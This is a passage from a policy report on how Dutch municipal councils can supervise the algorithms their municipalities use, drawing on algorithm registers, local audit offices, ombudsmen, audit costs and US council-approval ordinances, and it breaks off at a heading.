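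Training for councillors has been discussed for years. In the 2021–2022 session, the government told the Tweede Kamer that VNG was developing a "council academy" to improve councillors' digital literacy. The Rathenau Instituut recommended information evenings with experts. Councillors who had organised such evenings told the institute that their colleagues' attitudes could suddenly change, but it did not measure whether supervision later improved.

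Councils also lose knowledge when members leave after an election, as happened when new councils took office in 2026. Councillors who take a general course at the start of a term may have forgotten half of it by the time they discuss a particular system. A session shortly before a decision, with the actual system as the example, would probably help more. The council could invite residents whom the system would affect and councillors from a municipality that already uses it, as the Rathenau Instituut suggested.

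### Staff, a national centre and a paragraph in every proposal

The technical support that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommended in its 2025 paper for the Senate could go to each political group or to the council as a whole. Extra money for each group may achieve little in a small municipality, where it would pay for only a few hours of help per group each month. An adviser working for the council's clerk could help all groups. If five municipalities shared one full-time adviser, each council would have one day a week. The adviser could read the assessments, compare them with what the executive says and tell councillors when something is missing. The groups would still need to form their own opinions, and an adviser who works for all of them cannot recommend a position.

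A national centre could offer more support. The government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, recommended an AI coordination centre in 2021. In 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was still recommending one, or several centres of expertise, to help municipalities and local audit offices. The 2025 paper's six recommendations include sufficient access to independent support and expertise, but not a centre.

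The argument for a centre is that if dozens of municipalities use scan cars with similar problems, one team can study them once and tell every council what to ask. The authority pointed to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. In 2021 the institute helped the London borough of Camden develop a vision of how it should use data, through a survey and meetings with residents. According to the authority, this improved the public debate and the resulting policy. But Camden was drawing up principles, not examining a system in use, so the example does not show that such an institute helps councillors find faults.

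The authority wants the centre to support both the use of AI and its supervision. But a centre that has helped an executive choose a system will find it awkward to tell the council later that the choice was poor. Separate teams for the executive and the council might prevent this, provided that councils can approach theirs directly. Groningen already has an independent ethics committee on data and technology, which warned that the city's data management was not good enough to make full use of generative AI. But the committee advises the executive, so the council depends on the executive to pass the advice on.

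The most modest remedy, and perhaps the best place to start, is to add a paragraph to council proposals about any algorithm used to prepare the proposal or to be used in carrying it out. One municipality in the 2024 survey does this. In 2020 the Rathenau Instituut suggested a similar paragraph on the likely effects of digital technology and the choices still open. The paragraph reaches councillors who deal with welfare or parking in a document they have to read anyway. Its place in a political proposal also makes it harder to treat the system as office management.

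It has two weaknesses. Officials may write "not applicable" without checking, and a system that arrives through a software update never appears in a proposal. A council also needs the yearly list. With both, it would at least know which systems to ask about, and an adviser or a course could focus on them. Otherwise, even a council that spends a good deal on training could still learn about its own systems from the newspaper.

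Most of these remedies have not been seriously tested. Councillors in the focus groups liked a framework, but the groups did not show whether it helped them supervise better. Auditors evaluated the national algorithm framework in 2026, but only at eight central government organisations, most of which hardly knew it. Nobody appears to have compared councils that have an adviser, a question list or a training programme with councils that have none of these.

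Such a comparison would not be difficult. Suppose twenty councils want a shared adviser and there is money for ten. A lottery could decide which go first, and after a year researchers could count how many systems each council had discussed, how many questions the executive had answered and whether any system had changed as a result. Twenty councils are too few to detect a small effect, but a remedy with only a small effect may not be worth an adviser's salary. The authority could also repeat its 2024 survey among the new councils. It would learn more if it asked not only whether councillors feel able to do their job but also for checkable facts, such as when the council last received a list.

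## Do public algorithm registers tell representatives what they need to know?

Dutch councillors who have never received a list of the algorithms and AI systems their municipality uses can consult the national algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe theirs. How much councillors learn depends on which systems officials have entered and what they wrote about them.

### What an entry contains

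Officials fill in a fixed set of fields. A full entry covers the system's purpose, the trade-offs behind the decision to use it, the role of staff, the risks, the legal basis, the data, the technique and the supplier. Officials also classify each system as a high-risk AI system, an impactful algorithm or an "other algorithm". Impactful algorithms have legal consequences for people or influence how the government treats them.

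One municipal entry in the Algorithm Register describes ReadSpeaker, software that reads aloud the text on the municipality's website. The register's search results include a summary of it.

| Field | What the municipality entered | What a councillor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | ReadSpeaker reads out text on the website | Learn that the software exists and what it is for |
| Category | Other algorithms | Ask who chose the category, if the description suggests serious effects |
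| Impact assessment | Nothing | Ask whether anybody made one |
| Status | In use | Ask since when, and when the executive will evaluate it |
| Last change | 5 September 2024 | Ask what has changed since then |
| Publication standard | Version 1.0 | Look up which other fields officials could have filled in |

A councillor can stop after the first row when the software is this harmless. If the entry described a system that scores welfare applicants, the empty third row would matter most. The gap could mean that nobody made an assessment, or that somebody made one and forgot to enter it.

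The publication standard of the Ministerie van BZK treats empty fields in three ways. Some fields are compulsory, and the register does not publish an entry without them. Others always appear, with a notice if nobody filled them in. The rest disappear when they are empty, so readers who don't know the standard will not notice the gap. According to the standard, an organisation's internal register will probably need extra information, such as who is responsible for the algorithm. Councillors need that information too, so they know which alderman to question.

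A register field can be filled in and still mislead. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check contained claims about fairness that the system's pilot did not support. Rotterdam's entry on parking includes a promise of a human check, but a councillor would also want to know how many wrongful fines that check misses.

### From two cities to national registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first municipal AI registers in September 2020, with help from the Finnish company Saidot. Each register began with a handful of systems, including scan cars in Amsterdam and several chatbots in Helsinki. Around the same time, de Vries had so much trouble finding out which algorithms Dutch municipalities used that she wrote questions for councillors to ask their executives.

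The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022 with 109 entries. By February 2024 it had 291, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), and most municipalities were still missing. In a June 2023 report by the broadcaster NOS, the register was dismissed as a sham. When members of parliament asked about this, the state secretary said she was improving the register's fields and had made it easier to submit entries, but it was now up to public bodies to publish their algorithms (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

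The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a template for describing an algorithmic tool. It has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists, with details of the supplier, the data and the risks. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. This requirement is government policy rather than law, and English councils do not have to use the standard.

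In January 2025, almost a year after the template became compulsory for British departments, the Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published descriptions. The voluntary Dutch register had 675 entries that month. The difference overstates how much better the Netherlands did, because municipalities supplied most of the Dutch entries and many of them describe minor tools. Still, the British experience suggests that an obligation to publish does not fill a register if nobody enforces it.

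### How much is missing?

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. The figures for individual municipalities add up to 899, or 62% of the total. Of the 342 municipalities, 194 had at least one entry. The four largest cities accounted for 185 entries, and the other 190 municipalities averaged fewer than four each.

These counts reflect how diligently officials register algorithms more than how many they use. Asten, a municipality of some 17,000 residents, had 13 entries, while 's-Hertogenbosch, with about nine times as many residents, had one. Dordrecht, which once used a model to predict which students would leave school early, had none. It may have stopped using the model, but a councillor could not tell that from an empty list. Maastricht also had none, although the register has included its description of parking checks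 by scan car. The municipality may have withdrawn that entry or published it after June.

Some municipalities have since registered more algorithms. When Bagchi checked for Bits of Freedom in 2025, Almere had one entry and Nijmegen had none. By June 2026, Almere had 15 and Nijmegen had 4. Outside attention may have helped, but registrations were rising across the country anyway.

High-risk systems are still rare in the register. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted 25 in February 2025. By June 2026 there were 41, but their share of all entries had fallen from 3.6% to 2.8%. Another 653 entries described impactful algorithms, and 757, more than half of all entries, were in the category for everything else. The figures do not show whether officials are choosing too low a category or leaving high-risk systems out.

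Open State (2024), a foundation that campaigns for open government, estimated that the register covered about 2% of government algorithms after two years. The register had 675 entries, which would imply a total of about 34,000. This is a rough guess because no complete list exists, and the total depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm.

Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the algorithm had found most of them. In May 2025, the Court of Audit warned that information parents shared with their helpers could be used against them, because colleagues who look for abuse could read the helpers' notes. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report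 of 5 December, the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. After the childcare benefits scandal, members of parliament would certainly have wanted to know about such a system, but they would not have found it in the register.

### What auditors found in 37 entries

In September 2025, the state secretary for the interior announced that he had asked central government's audit service to examine the register's quality and completeness. The service studied 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Gemeente.nu summarised the results in October 2026.

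Officials nearly always completed the administrative fields properly, but they mostly departed from the publication standard in the substantive fields. They left the impact-assessment field empty in two thirds of the 37 entries. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

In the trade-offs field, officials had listed almost only advantages. Their reluctance to publish the drawbacks of their own projects is understandable, but it makes the field nearly useless for supervision. For the invented welfare system, an official could truthfully write that the model helps investigators find irregular claims, without telling councillors that it also leads to 225 needless investigations a year, which the council needs to weigh against that benefit.

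The empty assessment field may be the more serious gap. Open State reviewed the register of Justid, the justice ministry's information service, and reported that both citizens and experts found a lot of information missing, much of which was in the impact assessments (Justid, 2023). It recommended publishing the results of those assessments in the register. The value of linking to an assessment depends on its quality, though. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a study of the Dutch human rights assessment, and the study found that assessments varied greatly in depth.

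The finding on purchased algorithms matters most for municipalities. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering them, and two called this a blind spot. It was also sometimes unclear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it. If forty municipalities use the same scan-car software, the supplier could describe it once for all of them. But each municipality would have to add how it checks the photographs and what else it uses the cameras for, because it decides those things itself.

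The audit covered a small number of entries and no municipalities, so the proportions may differ in local government. Most municipalities have only a few entries, so councillors can read all of their own municipality's entries in an evening and count how many mention a disadvantage or contain an impact assessment.

### Should registration be compulsory?

As of late 2026, no Dutch law generally requires municipalities to use the national algorithm register. In 2022, the government promised the Tweede Kamer in a letter that it would make registration compulsory by law, but in September 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (BZK) told parliament that it did not consider a duty appropriate for the time being. *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), an internal BZK memo, gives as reasons that a legal duty would slow things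 down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly supervisory structure.

The ministry preferred agreements and audits. It wanted to develop the algorithm framework into standards that an independent auditor could check an organisation against. The executive would then account to the council for the auditor's statement, and regulators could build on that. This would be more useful to councils than a list, because someone other than the executive would have checked the facts. But even in central government, most organisations in the audit service's evaluation hardly knew the framework, so audits based on it may be a long way off in small municipalities.

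In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called for public bodies to be quickly placed under a duty to register their algorithms. It argued that the register contains only a selection of algorithms because registration is hardly compulsory, if at all. The ministry is right that a duty would cost money, since somebody would have to check 342 municipalities and many other bodies, and the British example supports this point. But under the ministry's approach, 148 municipalities still have no entries after three and a half years.

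Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) states that central government will register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026. Organisations may leave out details that would help fraudsters, such as selection criteria. The deadline does not apply to municipalities.

In July 2025, the Dutch government declined parliament's request to publish a list of all profiling algorithms in central government (Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025)). Parliament had first asked for a list of possibly unlawful algorithms. The government considered such a list no longer necessary after the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised that risk selection is lawful without a specific legal basis under certain conditions. That answer addresses only legality, and a member of parliament who wants to debate whether the government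 should profile people at all also needs a list of the lawful systems.

EU law will fill part of the gap from December 2027, when organisations will have to check that high-risk systems are in the EU database and carry out the rights assessment. Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026) urges organisations to prepare for the assessment in time. If officials keep classifying so few systems as high-risk, these duties will leave out most of the algorithms in the Dutch register.

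The ministry could also improve the entries without a new law, by refusing to publish any that leave the fields on trade-offs and impact assessments blank. But registration is voluntary, so officials might then not register their systems at all. A legal duty to register would prevent this, allowing the ministry to require more detail while also making the register more complete. A sensible compromise would be to keep registration optional for website software such as ReadSpeaker and require it only for systems that select, score or make decisions about people. Even without a new law, a council can ask its executive to register those systems by a fixed date, and can dismiss an alderman who keeps refusing.

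### Who reads the entries?

The best argument for a register is that it alerts councillors to systems they could not otherwise question. It can also help the organisation that fills it in. The Dutch consumer and markets authority, ACM, gained a clearer picture of its own algorithms partly through registration, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). This may be the greatest benefit in a municipality that isn't sure which algorithms it uses, because officials have to ask every department before they can publish anything.

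Registering algorithms takes time. The Dutch justice ministry, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, has had a project group for it since 2023. The group guides organisations through five phases, from putting the subject on the agenda to making registration routine, and helps them write descriptions in plain language. In a small municipality, the staff who run the systems would have to do this work as well.

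It is unclear whether many people read the Dutch algorithm register. The Dutch interior ministry had researchers interview 50 people about their use of it for a study published in October 2023, which identified politicians as one of the user groups. The interviewees wanted fewer empty or badly completed fields, better search and a way to look up algorithms by location, such as a postcode. They saw filling the register and reaching everyone as two of the main challenges. Interviews like these can't measure how many councillors have ever opened the site.

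Researchers and campaigners do use the register. Bits of Freedom (2025) consulted it when studying the ten largest municipalities, and the government says that regulators, scientists and other public bodies increasingly rely on it. The register can be useful even with few readers, because one journalist who finds a questionable system can bring it to the attention of a whole council. Selective registration is a more serious problem than a small readership. A councillor who doesn't know that the list is incomplete may find nothing alarming in it and conclude that there is nothing to ask about.

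### What a report to the council would add

Nobody has to respond to a register entry, but a report to the council goes to people who can demand an explanation and change the terms of the system's use. The report can also include, in confidence, details omitted from the public register, such as selection criteria.

The report can link to the register instead of repeating its descriptions, and give the results for each important system, such as the errors, complaints and costs in the yearly table for the welfare example. It should name the responsible alderman and list the systems the municipality has added, changed or withdrawn since the previous year. It should also state how many systems the executive has kept out of the register, and why, since outsiders cannot get that number from the register itself.

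Officials can also register a system after it has gone into use, when the contract limits what the council can change. During a 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, a member suggested that new impactful algorithms that process personal data should go to parliament first, so that members could debate them if necessary. A council could similarly ask the executive to send it the draft register entry, with the drawbacks filled in, before inviting bids, so that the entry would help the council decide.

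The council also needs a way to check that the list is complete. Its clerk could draw ten software contracts at random from the municipality's accounts and ask the responsible officials whether the software ranks, selects or scores anyone. If the municipality has 200 software contracts and two of the ten involve an unregistered system of this kind, the best estimate is that 40 of the 200 do. The real number could be far lower or higher because the sample is so small, but the executive would still have to explain the two that the clerk found.

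## What can local audit offices and ombudsmen add?

A council clerk who checks ten software contracts may find a system that is missing from the register, but won't learn whether the system works properly. A local audit office can investigate that. It chooses its own subjects and methods, has the legal right to examine the municipality's documents, and reports to the council. An ombudsman usually starts with a resident's complaint.

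### How auditors examine an algorithm

There was no concrete tool for testing a government algorithm until 2021, according to *Aandacht voor algoritmes* by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The Court therefore made one, the *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021), and put it online as a spreadsheet. Other Dutch audit organisations were eager to start but had struggled without a method, as the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports. In 2022 the Court tested nine government algorithms against the framework, and three passed. The audit offices of Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Utrecht have since used the framework too.

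Auditors first choose which systems to examine. For its first national study, the Court used a questionnaire, *Zicht op algoritmes*, to ask each ministry to name at most ten of its most important predictive or prescriptive algorithms and fill in a form about each. This is quick, but the audited organisation decides which systems the auditors see. Auditors who start from a public register have the same problem, unless they add a few systems from the municipality's software contracts.

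Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025) lists the questions that the city's auditors wanted to ask about each algorithm. They include what it is for, whether anyone has established that it achieves that purpose, where the data come from, who decided to use it, whether officials considered alternatives, and what effect they expected on residents and businesses.

The auditors then compare the answers with the framework's standards, which have five parts. For the invented welfare system, an auditor could ask questions like these.

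| Part of the framework | Possible question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who set the threshold, and who answers for it? | Decision memo, minutes |
| Model and data | Does the system flag some groups more often than their claims justify? | Test results, random sample |
| Privacy | Does it use only the permitted data? | Data protection assessment, list of inputs in the running version |
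| IT management | Who can change the threshold, and would anybody notice? | Access rights, log of changes |
| Ethics | Can the municipality explain a flag to the resident? | Letters to residents, replies to complaints |

When it examines IT management, the Court concentrates on access rights, software changes, security and continuity, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer. Ethics applies to all of the other four parts, and its principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency.

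Auditors should give more weight to evidence than to managers' answers, because a manager may sincerely believe that staff follow a rule when they don't. If a manager says that a description of the algorithm exists, the auditor should ask to see it, check that it matches the current version and find out whether the people who use the system know it. Utrecht's auditors planned to send questionnaires, assess the replies together with supporting documents, and discuss their assessment with the officials concerned.

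The municipality has two chances to respond. Officials first check the draft findings for factual errors. The audit office then writes its conclusions and recommendations and sends the whole report to the executive, which can dispute the conclusions and recommendations. The audit office adds an afterword and presents the report to the council. Gemeente Utrecht's *Handreiking Werkwijze Rekenkameronderzoek* (2021) explains to officials how to handle both rounds. They take months, but they make it harder for an alderman to tell the council that the auditors got the facts wrong.

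### Utrecht: good rules, little follow-up

Utrecht has had a public algorithm register since October 2020 and internal guidelines for using algorithms responsibly. In 2025 its audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, hired the consultancy PBLQ to find out whether the city follows them. The researchers interviewed staff and examined five of the 45 algorithms that the city considers high-impact. The audit office published the results on 2 December in *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter* (2025).

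The city's management sets the guidelines, but the departments that have to apply them do so unevenly. The city wants a person, never an algorithm, to make the decision, but the researchers found one algorithm that worked without human intervention. The city also wants an ethical assessment of every algorithm before use, but it does not properly track whether anyone carries out the recommended improvements.

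Follow-up of risks is weaker still. Departments are free to manage risks in their own way, staff get too little training in risk management, and the city does not consistently check whether its safeguards work. Suppose an assessment warns that a permit algorithm may wrongly refuse people who have just moved house, and a department promises to check those refusals by hand. If nobody verifies a year later that it does, the refusals may be going out unchecked even though the file lists the risk as under control.

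The council receives only general information about algorithms, and councillors told the researchers that they wanted it to be more specific and more up to date. The executive could not have given them much more, because the city has set no goals for its use of algorithms and so has no indicators to measure them by. The departments report little even to the city's own management. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Enerverend en leerzaam* (2026), the audit office's annual report, notes that a 2024 study of information security had found the same lack of central control. If the council had demanded a yearly report, the executive would first have had to collect the facts for itself.

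The register's descriptions of risks were also too vague, and the city did not explain how it decides that an algorithm is high-impact. That omission affected the audit as well, because the researchers chose their five cases from the algorithms the city had classed as high-impact.

The audit office made three recommendations, which Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) sets out on a single page:

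- improve the register and distinguish more clearly between high-impact and minor algorithms
- manage risks more centrally, make the ethical assessments less optional and train staff
- set clear indicators and agree with the council what information it will receive

The council adopted all three unanimously in January 2026, and the executive drew up an action plan. The audit office intended to comment on the plan later that year.

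A unanimous vote does not guarantee that the executive will carry out the plan. In May 2025 the audit office had found that the executive's yearly account of how it carries out such decisions was incomplete, and the executive promised to improve it. The councillors who voted in January also faced elections two months later. Their successors can hold the executive to the plan only if somebody tells them about it.

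The audit gives good evidence about how the city manages its algorithms, but much less about how they affect people. The auditors decided beforehand not to survey residents. Five cases out of 45 are also too few to show how many of the others have the same faults. The audit did not cover algorithms used by the city's partners and contractors, although several council parties had asked about them. The research plan states that the audit office has no powers there, but Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Jaarplan 2025* (2024) explains that a 2023 law extended its powers to organisations that have an administrative or financial relationship with the municipality. The extension may cover only some partners. A council can avoid this doubt by writing the audit office's access into the contract.

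### Three other municipalities

Auditors have also examined algorithms in Amsterdam, in Enschede in the east of the country, and in IJsselstein, a small town near Utrecht.

| | Amsterdam, 2023 | IJsselstein, October 2024 | Enschede, January 2025 | Utrecht, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3 examined | 4 found | 70 found | 5 of 45 examined |
| Main finding | City's controls cover 49 of 61 risks | No policy and no full overview | No policy adopted by the council; some risks probably rated too low | Policy exists, but departments apply it unevenly |
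| Executive's response | Accepted all five recommendations | Prefers to follow national developments | Agreed in general, but did not promise new risk ratings | Drew up a plan of action |

The number of algorithms found is a poor guide to which municipality uses more. Enschede's auditors noted that the total would be practically infinite if spreadsheet formulas counted, so they listed only algorithms that affect services. They also left out those used by joint bodies such as the regional tax office. The four algorithms found in IJsselstein were used mainly by joint bodies and outside companies, so a search like Enschede's would have missed most of them.

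Rekenkamer Enschede's *Siri, ChatGPT en hun collega's* shows how an audit can produce the overview that a council lacks. The municipality had no overview of its algorithms when the research began. PBLQ's researchers and municipal staff went through the services and described what each algorithm does. Of the 70 they found, four had learned from data and most followed rules that people had written. The national register contained one Enschede algorithm, a program that helps staff black out personal details in documents.

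Officials in Enschede had rated two of the 70 algorithms as high-risk. One supports enforcement in public places, and the other helps decide which residents with payment arrears get help first. The auditors doubted that there were only two, because the municipality also used algorithms for recruitment, passport applications and elections, and had sometimes rated risks lower than they would be under the EU AI Act. They asked the municipality to assess the risks again. The executive replied that it was aware of the issue, rated risks continuously and followed national and legal rules (*Eindrapport Rekenkamer Enschede "Siri, ChatGPT, en hun collega's"*, 2025). It didn't say whether anyone would look again at the algorithms in question, so councillors could have asked about that.

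IJsselstein also uses an algorithm to spot payment arrears early. Vankan and de Moor (2024) found in *Algoritmen in IJsselstein* that staff handled the town's four algorithms with care, and the town's audit office concluded that the risks were limited because the algorithms were simple. Enschede put the same kind of tool in its highest category. The tools may differ in detail, but simplicity is a poor reason for reassurance, as Robodebt's income averaging showed. The consequences for a family whom the rule overlooks or wrongly singles out matter more than how simple the rule is.

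IJsselstein's executive agreed with the findings but not with the main remedy. It called the town a late follower in computing, said money and staff were scarce, and preferred to wait for national rules before developing its own policy. The audit office said it understood this, but that staff already needed to know what they may and may not do, for instance when buying software. The audit office has the better argument on purchasing, because suppliers will not wait until the town is ready. But a short list of minimum contract terms, which a small town can copy from a larger city, would address most of the audit office's concern.

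Amsterdam's audit dealt most directly with political choices. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the auditors wanted the executive itself to decide whether an algorithm is fair, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should aim to be that its algorithms are unbiased. In October 2023, the executive promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval and that it would hold the discussion in the first half of 2024. A few weeks later, the alderman stopped Smart Check because nobody could be certain that it would not discriminate. The project thus ended on a question that the auditors had raised but the city had not yet answered. If the auditors had raised it two years earlier, the council might have answered it before the pilot.

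Auditors in all four municipalities wanted the council to be better informed or more involved. Their agreement carries a little less weight because PBLQ did the research in both Enschede and Utrecht and probably asked similar questions. Audit offices also decide for themselves whether to study this subject, so the four municipalities may not be typical.

### What audit offices can afford

In its 2024 survey, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also questioned 35 local audit offices. More than half considered themselves competent to examine AI. It isn't clear whether this means that the subject falls within their mandate, as in the authority's text, or that they are sufficiently equipped, as in the label on its graph. Fewer than one in ten (at most three of the 35) had published anything on AI in the past five years. More than 90% did not know whether they would examine it in the coming years.

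The figure for publications may already be out of date. The IJsselstein, Enschede and Utrecht audits all appeared after the survey, and by November 2025 Deventer's audit office had reported on AI too. Many offices had also existed in their current form only since the 2023 law. Money is the more lasting obstacle, as many offices can pay for only one or two studies a year. One respondent had €30,000 a year for all its research, and its members and staff together had one or two days a week for the work. It considered a study of algorithms beyond its means.

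Utrecht's audit office had a budget of €742,000 for 2025 and nearly five full-time staff, enough for three or four studies a year. It spent slightly more than its budget, so the average study cost between about €190,000 and €260,000. Even this office put off studying government AI when it set its 2024 programme, and later hired a consultancy to do most of the work.

After the municipal elections of March 2026, the new coalitions in Utrecht and Pijnacker-Nootdorp, a municipality near The Hague, planned to spend less on their audit offices. Castenmiller (2026), in *Waarom bezuinigen op de rekenkamer?*, puts the cuts at about €150,000 a year in Utrecht and about 30% of the budget in Pijnacker-Nootdorp. He is a senior researcher at PBLQ, which sells its services to audit offices, so he has an interest in the matter. He quotes the Utrecht parties as saying that they had looked at the council's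 own spending and arrived at a saving on the audit office. He writes that the Pijnacker-Nootdorp coalition gave no reason in its programme.

If his figure is right, Utrecht's audit office would lose about a fifth of its 2025 budget, or most of the cost of one study a year. For the city, €150,000 is a small amount, roughly 0.1% of the €122 million or so in savings and extra income that Gemeente Utrecht's coalition agreement for 2026–2030 lists for the final year.

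The coalitions can argue that an audit office should share in the cuts when a city raises property tax and reduces its policy staff, as Utrecht plans to do. Audit offices also sometimes fail to complete their work. In 2025 Utrecht's audit office stopped a study of a poor neighbourhood halfway because the material fell below its own standards, which upset both residents and councillors. But the councils had been using the advice they now wanted less of. Utrecht's council had adopted the recommendations on algorithms a few months earlier, and in late 2025 Pijnacker-Nootdorp's council rewrote its rules on financial reserves partly on its audit office's advice (Gemeente Pijnacker-Nootdorp, 2025). Councillors who cut the audit office's budget still have the same duty to check the executive, but with less help.

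### What ombudsmen see

Residents' complaints can alert an ombudsman to problems that no auditor was looking for. The case of the driver who received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp would suit an ombudsman. One such case may be bad luck, but ten complaints about the same car park suggest a faulty process, which the ombudsman can then investigate on behalf of people who never complained.

The best-known Dutch work on automated decisions comes from the national ombudsman, who also handles complaints about municipalities that have no ombudsman of their own. After a critical report on childcare benefits in 2017, the ombudsman published another on the government's use of data, *De burger is geen dataset* ("The citizen is not a dataset"). Such advice can make slow progress. The government replied in May 2021, and the reply was on a parliamentary committee's agenda in February 2023, according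 to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023).

Studies of particular AI systems by municipal ombudsmen are hard to find, probably in part because residents who complain about a home visit may not know that a risk score led to it. Whenever someone complains about a check, a fine or a refusal, ombudsmen could therefore ask whether software played a part. They would still depend on honest answers, which the Australian ombudsman did not get about Robodebt.

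Complaints and audits work better together. Utrecht's audit office regularly meets the city's ombudsman to discuss how they can help each other. The ombudsman could pass on a pattern of complaints without the complainants' names, and the auditors could then examine the system behind it. Even a system that draws no complaints needs an occasional audit, because the people it harms most may be the least likely to complain.

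### Should audits be compulsory, and who would pay?

A municipal AI system currently gets an independent audit only if somebody chooses to order one. In its 2024 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposed a legal duty to have public AI systems that affect people audited, whether simple or complex. A professional auditor would work from clear criteria set in advance, and the results would go to the council and residents.

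The cost would be considerable. Utrecht's audit office paid €65,872 for outside work in 2025, mostly for the algorithm study and a telephone survey on home help. If the whole sum had gone to the study, each of the five algorithms would have cost about €13,000 to examine, not counting the office's own staff. At that rate, examining all 45 high-impact algorithms once every three years would cost about €200,000 a year. A small municipality with ten systems that select or score people would pay about €44,000 a year, nearly one and a half times the entire budget of the poorest office in the survey. These are rough figures, and a thorough technical test could cost much more.

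Municipalities could share part of the work. The association of Dutch audit offices already organises a yearly study in which many offices examine one theme with the same method. In 2025, researchers from Radboud University studied underspending with 138 participating municipalities, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rekenkamerbrief Onderbesteding* (2026). A similar study of scan cars or welfare checks would give every council figures to compare with its neighbours', and the office with €30,000 could take part.

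A shared study cannot cover each place in great depth. Joint work can also be slow. Rekenkamer Westerkwartier and a regional audit office had to postpone a joint report on a subject other than AI, partly because they had to consult several governments. It makes sense to divide the work by subject. One team could test software that forty municipalities share, and if the test cost €60,000, each municipality would pay €1,500. Each would still have to examine its own threshold, its own staff's checks and what happens to the people the software picks out.

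The government prefers its plan for audit statements, in which an independent auditor judges a whole organisation rather than each system. In September 2025, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told parliament that it had asked a government centre for information security and privacy to develop the standards with the IT audit profession.

A statement of this kind would be cheaper and easier to repeat every year. It would have helped in Utrecht, where the main fault was that nobody checked whether departments followed the rules. But an auditor can only check whether a municipality meets the standards. A welfare model could meet all of them even if the council objects to profiling welfare applicants at all. Smart Check had also passed a review by Deloitte before its pilot went wrong. Councillors might also stop asking questions after a clean statement.

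If the executive hires the IT auditor, it chooses and pays the person who judges it. Dutch councils already appoint the accountant who checks the municipality's annual accounts, and they could appoint the IT auditor in the same way. The auditor's statement should then go to the council in full, with a list of the systems examined and the faults found in each.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants national politicians to support local supervision with money and expertise, but its proposal does not specify who would pay for the compulsory audits. Without extra money, municipalities would have to fund them from existing budgets, as Gemeente Deventer promised to do for the measures in its *Bestuurlijke reactie rekenkamerrapport AI* (2025). A council might then cut its audit office further to pay for them. That would be a bad exchange, because an auditor with a checklist cannot replace the audit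 office in asking whether a system is worth having.

At first, the duty should therefore cover only systems that select, score or make decisions about people, and require audits only before first use and at each renewal. Suppliers can pay for the shared test of their software and will recover the cost through their prices. The state can pay for the standards and for audits in small municipalities, since it would be imposing the duty. Larger cities can pay for their own local checks, as long as the money does not come from the audit office's budget.

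## What happens where a council must approve a technology first?

The decision points in the previous proposals work only if the executive respects them. Some American cities have made one of them law. In Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, a city department needs the council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology. New York City has tried to supervise its algorithms without giving the council a vote on each system.

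### The steps, from impact report to lawsuit

Seattle's ordinance took effect in September 2017. It requires departments to get council approval before they acquire surveillance technology that raises concerns about privacy or other civil liberties (City of Seattle, 2018). Staff must submit any new non-standard technology for screening, and the IT department decides whether it counts as surveillance. If it does, the department that wants it writes an impact report covering the rules for using the technology, the data it will collect and the staff who will operate it. According to Government Technology, a 2018 amendment added an outside working group of seven people, most of whom represent marginalised communities.

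Seattle's police used this procedure for street cameras and for a real-time crime centre, where officers watch camera feeds and combine them with police databases.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Impact report | The police wrote one for the cameras and one for the centre's software |
| Public comment | Residents could respond from 5 February to 12 April 2024 |
| Advisory group | A majority did not support the pilot |
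| Council vote | The council approved both on 8 October 2024 |
| Yearly report | The IT department planned to include both in full in September 2026 |

Oakland's yearly step is more demanding under its written rules. Staff must report on every approved technology to the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of volunteers. The commission must then either tell the council that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs or recommend that the city stop using it or change the rules for its use. The council therefore gets an explicit opinion each year as well as figures.

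Residents of San Diego can sue the city for breaking the ordinance. Before adopting the law in 2022, the council voted 5 to 4 to limit attorney fees in such cases, Voice of San Diego reported. The San Diego Reader gives the limit as $15,000. A dispute over a complex system can cost more than that, so residents may struggle to find a lawyer.

### Which AI systems the laws cover

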